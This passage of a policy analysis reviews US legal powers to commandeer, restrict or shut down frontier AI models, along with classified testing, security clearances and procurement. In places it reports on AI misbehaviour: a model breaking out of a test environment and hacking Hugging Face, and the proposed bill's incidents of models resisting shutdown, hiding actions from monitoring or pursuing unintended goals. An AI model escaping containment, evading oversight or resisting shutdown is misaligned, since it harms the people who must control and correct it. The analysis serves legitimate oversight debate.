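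The most familiar emergency power is the priority order, which puts a government contract ahead of a company's other customers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these orders as routine in defence purchasing, including for software. A priority order to a frontier developer would give the government faster access to the same product that everyone else can buy.

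The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used these powers to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

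A separate part of the Act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their largest training runs, safety test results and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials can use the information power to learn that a dangerous model exists, but not to stop anyone from training it.

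#### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to drop these limits.

Rozenshtein identifies two demands the government might have made, one of which was that Anthropic supply the existing model without the contractual limits. Officials would argue that the product was unchanged and only the terms of sale differed. Anthropic would reply that it sells no such product to anyone. The allocation power is worded broadly enough to give the government a slight advantage on this point.

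Alternatively, the government could have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training. That looks much more like demanding a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a federal magistrate judge in New York rejected in one case. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a developer's choices about what its model will and won't generate may count as its expression.

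Hegseth's deadline passed without a DPA order, and the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. A company that defies an order under the DPA's compulsion powers risks a criminal conviction, with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prospect of prison seriously, so most companies would obey first and go to court afterwards.

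#### Whether the Act can stop a model

The DPA is much better suited to obtaining a model than to stopping one, because Congress designed it to increase supply. A president could try to use the allocation power to reassign a data centre from a training run to other work. But to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Computing power might qualify. A finished model is harder to call scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

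Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is set to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved the deadline from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and it became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Later that month, Trump named the DPA among the powers he already had to deal with AI threats, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*.

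The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the Defense Production Act a longer renewal, to September 2031, and limit its priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The limit on priority powers would restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

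### Economic and communications powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. A president who declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury Department already uses this power to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so the power covers remote access more clearly than export law does. The government could use it to cut off a foreign buyer or a whole country within a day.

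An exemption in IEEPA, known as the Berman Amendment, bars the president from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, and Congress later had to pass a separate law against the app. A chatbot's replies are mostly text, so a developer or its customers would make the same argument, as Legion did in its complaint. But the exemption does not protect items whose export the government already controls for reasons such as non-proliferation.

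IEEPA would also be a poor tool against a danger inside the United States, because it does not cover an American company training a model for its own use unless officials can identify a foreign interest in the transaction. Courts may also resist creative readings of the law. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 against the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, which relied on IEEPA.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of "wire communication" facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, provided the government compensates the owners. The definition covers equipment and services incidental to sending signals by wire or cable, which could plausibly include a data centre's internet connections. Cutting those connections would stop customers from reaching a model and make it harder for a misbehaving model to act outside the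 building. Section 706 would not obviously allow officials to stop a computation inside the building. No president has used it to close part of the internet, and a president would have trouble describing a jailbreak as a threat of war.

None of these statutes clearly allows the federal government to order an American company to stop training a model in the United States. The June letter did not order Anthropic to stop either, and the company's American employees could go on training and using both models internally. Even the federal government therefore has only part of the power it would need in an emergency that began inside a developer's own systems.

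### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would fill some of this gap. That week one of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from running and shut it down entirely. They would have 15 days to report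 a "covered incident".

The department could order a shutdown or a milder measure once it determined that a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
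- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

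The bill would not have authorised the June order, since a jailbreak by a human user is not a covered incident. It also requires that an incident has already occurred, so officials could not use it to stop a release they expected to be dangerous. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal use would seem not to count as a covered company for that model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI could have argued over whether that exclusion covered the Hugging Face attack. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

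### What other governments could do

#### A state attorney general

A state attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two, and in California a fuller hearing normally follows within 15 days. A California court has authority over a company headquartered in San Francisco and could order it to stop conduct in its own offices, including training. A court order could therefore cover internal use better than the June letter did.

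The attorney general would have to show that the company was probably breaking a law, and no state has a general ban on training a dangerous model. In California the most promising route starts with SB 53, which penalises a developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. If a release violated the framework, the attorney general could argue that it was also an unlawful business practice, which state courts can forbid. No court has tested this argument, and it would not work against a developer whose framework allowed the release. A danger known only from federal intelligence would be even harder to prove, because the federal government can refuse to let secret evidence into the case.

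#### A governor

Governors can act faster than courts. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim an emergency when people in the state face extreme peril, and it lists "cyberterrorism" among the causes. The governor's orders then have the force of law. The Act also lets the governor commandeer private property, with payment, which makes it the closest state equivalent to the federal Defense Production Act.

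California's governor used the state's Emergency Services Act to close businesses in March 2020, so a governor could clearly use it to close an office or a data centre. But nobody has applied it to an AI model, and a model running on servers in several states would keep running elsewhere unless the company cooperated. Disobeying a governor's order is a misdemeanour that carries at most a $1,000 fine and six months in jail. If the federal government wanted the model to stay online, for example because the armed forces relied on it, the company would have a strong argument that federal law overrode the order. A governor who had seen classified evidence of the danger could not publish it to justify the order.

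#### A foreign market ban

A foreign government can forbid a developer from offering a model to its residents. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within days. Service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. The order did not affect users in other countries or training in the United States. The European Union can similarly order a model withdrawn across a much larger market.

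A foreign government has more control if the developer's computers are on its territory, because it could order a training run there to stop and send police to enforce the order. Some foreign governments also have intelligence services that could supply their own secret evidence. But these governments may still depend on the US government for access to the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when the June order ended its tests.

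| Power | Speed | Reach over training and internal use | Use of secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Same day | Foreign staff only | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Days | Can compel supply; power to stop training is untested | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Fast, but only after an incident | Models that customers also use | Yes |
| State injunction | Days to weeks | Good, if a state law forbids the conduct | Very limited |
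| Governor's order | Hours | Property inside the state; untested for AI | Governor may see some but cannot reveal it |
| Foreign market ban | Days to weeks | None, unless the computers are in that country | Own intelligence only |

Other governments are therefore a *partial* substitute for the power to stop a model. They could deal with an open and obvious danger, especially if the developer was willing to cooperate. They would do badly against a danger known only from intelligence, or one that required a nationwide shutdown within hours. There is *no substitute* for the power to commandeer a model for national defence, because a governor's power ends at the state line and a foreign government cannot commandeer a model from a company in California.

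### The danger of the power itself

An emergency power that works quickly and in secret is easy to abuse. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This led people to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Next Web similarly objected that the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to the same administration. A state could at most sue if such an order harmed it, for instance by cutting off researchers at a public university.

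In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and define a process.

Published standards would probably have made the most difference in June. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how hard they are to discover. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on added ability. Officials could still have issued the order, but they would have had to explain why they departed from the scale. A scale that developers write for themselves may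 be too lenient, which is a reason for CAISI or another public body to write the final version.

Judges often defer to the executive on national security, so judicial review offers less protection than it appears to. In the litigation over the supply chain label, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Later that month, a divided D.C. Circuit panel sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to the same court.

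A time limit works even if judges are unwilling to second-guess intelligence. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", and the AI Kill Switch Act also sets no end date for a shutdown order. By contrast, a restraining order that a federal judge grants without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the June order once before lifting it. In a real emergency, officials should have little trouble showing after two weeks that the danger continues.

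These limits would protect developers only if Congress also applied them to export law. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change the "is informed" letter, so an official could avoid the new procedure by sending such a letter instead.

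## Classified testing and security clearances

Testers have to know what would work in a real weapon to judge whether a model could help build one. A chatbot can describe a nuclear bomb fluently but get the physics wrong, and a tester without weapons expertise might not notice. Governments keep much of this knowledge secret, so some tests are open only to people with a *security clearance*. A clearance is a national government's decision that a person or site may receive classified information.

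Secrecy is strictest for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from library books. In 1979 the federal government used the Act to get a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. Biology is more open because scientists publish most research on dangerous pathogens, though some details of past weapons programmes and current threats remain classified. In cybersecurity, the main secrets are software flaws that intelligence agencies have found but not disclosed, and what those agencies know about foreign hackers.

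Developers know their own models but don't know these secrets. Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but lack the national security expertise and commercial incentives to manage the risks. A good weapons test therefore needs a company and a government to work together, even though each has information it cannot show the other.

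### The nuclear classifier, from access to result

The best-documented example is a joint project of Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. They built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

The partnership began in April 2024. Anthropic gave NNSA staff access to its Claude models in a secure environment, and for a year they red-teamed the models, trying to draw out dangerous answers. NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier.

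Checking the classifier was harder, according to Anthropic, because NNSA could not share secrets and the company did not want to share users' conversations. They used artificial conversations instead. Anthropic used NNSA's example prompts to generate more than 300 test prompts, a figure given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, whose experts checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

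In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts it mislabeled are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones it missed. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful.

If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could still flag none of them. In real conversations, nearly everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is a student, a worried citizen or a novelist. Suppose 100,000 people ask Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them want to build a weapon. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless people along with the nine or ten real cases.

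Anthropic saw false alarms after it began using the classifier on a share of real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

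The project shows how a government can turn secret knowledge into a tool that uncleared people can use. If NNSA withdrew, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, and other developers could copy the method, which Anthropic said it would share through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But nobody outside NNSA could tell whether the list of warning signs was out of date, or whether a new model had learned something the list missed. Anthropic's account gives only the classifier's accuracy, not what a year of red-teaming revealed about how much Claude could help a bomb-maker.

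### The executive order of June 2026

The nuclear project covered one company and one weapon. A broader programme for cyber weapons followed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a system for assessing such models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks.

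The system has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model passes it. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and fix flaws in important systems such as banks and power grids.

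The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which Trump rejected hours before a planned signing ceremony. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported that David Sacks, who reportedly led opposition to the draft, welcomed the change because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

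Developers can decline to hand over a model, but it can still receive the label because the NSA may assess any model it can obtain. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". The benchmark for the label covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not receive it.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the order's text when it used export law against Anthropic's models ten days after the order, though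 it did weaken the impression that cooperation was voluntary.

#### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but decided not to publish it. The Next Web reported that the benchmark and threshold were classified but the framework was not. On August 4, the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

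Most of what is known comes from attendees and people who spoke to them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. The government keeps submitted models in high-security environments and logs all access.

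The framework reportedly also limits access by the developer's own employees during the review. That could be an important safeguard, because companies often use their most capable models internally for months before release. The June 12 order against Anthropic did not stop its American staff from using its models this way. But a limit that lasts 30 days and starts when a model is nearly finished would miss most of that internal use.

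Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. This makes some sense, since nobody can restrict a model's early users after its weights are public, but it leaves out the Chinese models that worry American officials most. Smaller American companies that publish their weights also fear that this exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government's first response, in September, was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. Officials also agreed that month to a narrower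 search but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld that document under three exemptions, for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified, unless the document includes details of the benchmark. The third would be weak if officials had given companies the same document. A court may eventually decide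 both points.

#### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. OpenAI said it had limited the June 26 release to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed the next day.

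The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had taken the same view on the day of the limited release. The first think tank is on the left and the second on the right, so the complaint does not come only from the president's opponents.

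A developer may limit a first release without officials forcing it to, as Anthropic did with the Mythos preview, which it gave to about 150 organisations so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. But Altman's remark shows that OpenAI would not have chosen a limited release for GPT-5.6. The restriction lasted 13 days, a small burden if officials found something important in that time. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, or whether they held OpenAI and Anthropic to the same standard.

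### CAISI's reduced role

Before Executive Order 14409, CAISI was the main federal body testing frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release, but did not require it to publish the results. CAISI published some of its work anyway, including reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under the order, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the bodies that the NSA, CISA and the Treasury consult.

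CAISI was already in trouble by then. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

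Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that businesses used its reports to avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Department to justify the removals and the block on reports, and complained that CAISI still had no permanent director.

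Despite the pause, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint test of a Chinese model, on July 23. Officials may be more willing to publish weaknesses in Chinese models than in American ones, though Khanna also accused CAISI of withholding findings about how Chinese models manipulate content.

### Reasons for secrecy, and objections to it

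The NSA has good reasons to keep its benchmark secret. If the test includes security flaws that the agency has found but not disclosed, publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A secret test is also harder to cheat on. Developers can train a model on a published benchmark, deliberately or because the questions end up in its training data, and its score is then a poor measure of its abilities.

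These reasons don't extend to the rest of the system. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Even a developer may not learn why its own model crossed the threshold if its staff lack clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

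Choosing trusted partners is the part most open to abuse, because early access to a powerful model is valuable. Officials could secretly favour a political ally or a company's competitor. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing partners. It also proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the benchmark. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and developers do not pay them.

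The government has published rules for secret decisions before. In 2017 the White House released the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. The charter names the agencies involved and lists what they have to weigh, without revealing any flaws. A similar document for frontier models could set out who reviews them, for how long and on what grounds, since the case for keeping those details secret is weak.

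### Who gets a clearance

#### A person

People can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor already doing classified work, sponsors them for a job that needs one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, then check records and may interview friends and neighbours. An official weighs the results against 13 published guidelines. A successful applicant signs a lifelong non-disclosure agreement and can see only the classified information that a particular job requires. The Energy Department runs a parallel system for nuclear secrets.

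Courts rarely question a decision to refuse a security clearance. In the main precedent, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problems. He lost his job and appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could not review the Navy's reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one means predicting how a person will behave, and the Court thought outsiders could not easily judge that prediction. The ruling left Congress free to provide for more review.

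The ruling makes clearances easy to use as punishment. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims. In 2025 federal judges struck down orders against four law firms, which included suspending clearances, because they found that the government was retaliating against the firms. A developer in the same position could also argue retaliation, but it would lose access to classified work while the case went on.

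Getting clearances for foreign staff is a larger practical problem for AI companies. Normally, only US citizens can hold one. Agencies can give a non-citizen with rare expertise a limited authorisation, up to the Secret level, but they seldom do. Citizens with close family in China may face a long investigation or a refusal. Many leading AI researchers come from abroad, so the people who understand a model best may be unable to see the results of a classified test on it.

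#### A company site

A company that wants to keep classified information on its premises also needs a facility clearance. This too requires a sponsor with a real need to share classified information, so a developer can't get a clearance just to be ready for a warning. The company must sign a security agreement with the government, appoint a security officer and have its senior managers personally cleared. Inspectors then approve the rooms, safes and computers. The most sensitive intelligence requires a specially built room.

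The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to declare its foreign shareholders, loans and income, and officials decide whether a foreign interest could affect how the company handles secrets. If a foreign investor has a small stake and can't appoint a director, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens. Frontier developers have raised money from investors such as SoftBank of Japan and GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, and each new funding round can prompt another review.

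#### A state official

State officials depend on the same federal decisions. Under Executive Order 13549, a federal agency must sponsor them and decide whether they qualify, and the Department of Homeland Security manages the programme. Other federal agencies must then accept the clearance. Most state officials cannot be cleared above Secret, so they cannot see the most sensitive intelligence, and a state normally cannot store anything above Secret in its own buildings.

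US states can't provide a substitute for classified nuclear testing of AI models, even with a weapons laboratory nearby. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two main American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, is about an hour's drive from the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the University of California helps to run it. However, the laboratory works under a federal contract, and its scientists can't share classified information with the state government. A state could hire retired weapons designers, but they would commit a crime if they used that information to grade a model's answers.

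### Warning developers about spies

A developer may need classified information to protect its model as well as to test it. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer at a frontier developer. The agency first has to decide whether a warning would expose how it learned this. It can then brief someone at the company who has a security clearance, or write an unclassified warning that leaves out the source. American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people about threats of murder, serious injury or kidnapping, but no such duty to warn a company that someone plans to steal its model weights.

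Briefing one cleared executive often isn't enough, because the executive can't tell an uncleared engineer which server to check or which colleague to watch unless the agency has also approved an unclassified instruction. Developers therefore need clearances for a few people in security roles and an agreed way to pass instructions to uncleared staff. The programme that covers state officials also lets Homeland Security clear private-sector staff, without requiring a full facility clearance if they read the material at a government site.

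National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the June executive order, could improve matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing, technical support and shared information. But a government that asks for early access to the best models becomes partly responsible for protecting them because, as the Service also warns, collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers another target.

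Companies can do much to protect their models without classified information. They can encrypt weights, limit who may copy them, monitor large transfers and vet staff. Google's investigators found that an engineer, Linwei Ding, had uploaded confidential files on its AI chips to a personal account, and US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing them. But a foreign state can attack with tools that no company has seen. RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection for model weights in 2024. It judged that the highest, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

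A state government can't supply such warnings, but it could require ordinary security measures and fund training, which would reduce the damage if federal warnings stopped. Allied intelligence services could partly replace federal warnings by alerting a developer directly, particularly about attacks on its offices in their own countries, but they would often need American consent to pass on anything they had learned from the United States.

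### What evaluators can measure without secrets

An independent evaluator can often test a model with a harmless task that needs the same skill as a dangerous one. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how evaluators ask short questions about biological weapons and set tasks with many steps, such as designing a genetic sequence and writing the laboratory protocol for it. They may also ask a model to engineer a harmless organism, to see how inventive it would be with a dangerous one. Developers hire outside firms such as Deloitte and Nemesys Insights to help.

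No one needed a security clearance to write or mark the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The test shows that a model can help with difficult laboratory work, which is useful for making vaccines as well as weapons, but it can't show whether someone could turn a pathogen into a working weapon.

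Cyber tests are more realistic, because a program either breaks into the target or it doesn't. In their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and the British institute used ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how often it can build a complete working exploit. An outside group could run this kind of test with published flaws or with software it had deliberately made vulnerable. Without classified information, it could not compare the model with a foreign government's hacking tools, or tell whether the NSA already knew about a flaw the model found.

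| Area | What open tests can measure | What they must leave out | Substitute for federal testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Textbook physics; refusal of obvious requests | Whether design advice would work | None in US states; partial in foreign nuclear powers |
| Biological | Laboratory skill; work with harmless organisms | Secret knowledge of weaponisation and of hostile groups | Partial |
| Cyber | Ability to find and exploit flaws | Comparison with secret flaws and tools | Partial, but nearly full for measuring ability |

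Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons scientists, so either government could in principle repeat NNSA's work. Some British knowledge came from the United States under a 1958 agreement that restricts who may see it. A foreign tester would also need access to the model. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), it was still unresolved in October whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign testers could lose early access even to models that American developers want to share.

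The NSA's ambitions may also affect outside testers. At the end of August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Every developer has limited time and staff, and a company preparing a launch will put the NSA's requests ahead of a university's.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for going further and classifying a developer's own research, since the Act covers nuclear research done outside government. But a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Congress would also have to pass a new law, which could make much of today's independent testing illegal for people without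 clearances, because their results might be secret from the moment they wrote them down.

### When export law restricts the test

Export law already creates a smaller version of that problem. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many of the world's best biosecurity experts are foreign citizens. An American company that shows them a controlled test result may therefore be making a deemed export.

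Commerce Department controls apply to unpublished methods for producing the Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. State Department controls apply to military technology, including pathogens modified for use as weapons. Both exempt public information, but a company's confidential test results usually don't qualify. A model can also combine public facts into new information that the exemption doesn't cover.

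Commerce's rules are more flexible than the State Department's. They require no licence to share some biological technology with citizens of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. They also exempt some official biodefence work by foreign government agencies. The State Department normally requires permission to share controlled data with any foreign citizen, and its exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude biological agents. Both departments can issue permits that last several years, but getting the first one may take a month or more, and developers often want to finish their tests within weeks.

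A company in a hurry can wait for the permit and let competitors go ahead, use only American testers and lose expertise, or test less. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing, and asked for a general permit covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. American citizens face some legal risk too, because the Commerce Department forbids them to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not cover a good-faith safety test, but they want officials to say so.

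Export law also gives companies a reason to test their models, since a developer may be liable for what its public model reveals to foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. This would remove the delay but keep that liability. Only the federal government can grant the exemption. A testing institute run by California would need the State Department's permission before a British scientist on its staff could read a controlled result about weaponised anthrax.

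## Government purchasing as leverage over developers

A government can also influence developers as a customer. This takes less legal authority than regulation, because a buyer can turn down a product for almost any reason. However, a government's purchasing terms affect only companies that want to sell to it.

### How a buyer sets safety terms

If the Department of Veterans Affairs wants an AI assistant to summarise patients' records, its tender might require bidders to show that fewer than one in a thousand summaries contain a diagnosis that isn't in the patient's record.

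The winner signs a contract that makes this requirement legally binding. Other clauses might bar the company from training its models on patients' records, or require it to report serious errors within three days. The department would also want notice before the company replaced the underlying model, since a new model could make the earlier test results useless.

The department then needs proof that the company is keeping its promises. It can run its own tests, inspect the company's documents or accept a signed certification. Certification is the cheapest and weakest option, but a company that lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

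If a company breaks the terms of its contract, the department can end the contract. The government can also debar a company from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years, after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Supply chain laws go further by excluding a company's products even when another contractor supplies them. A contractor that finds it has used or supplied an excluded product must report this within three business days and, within ten, submit a plan to fix it, according to a client alert from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

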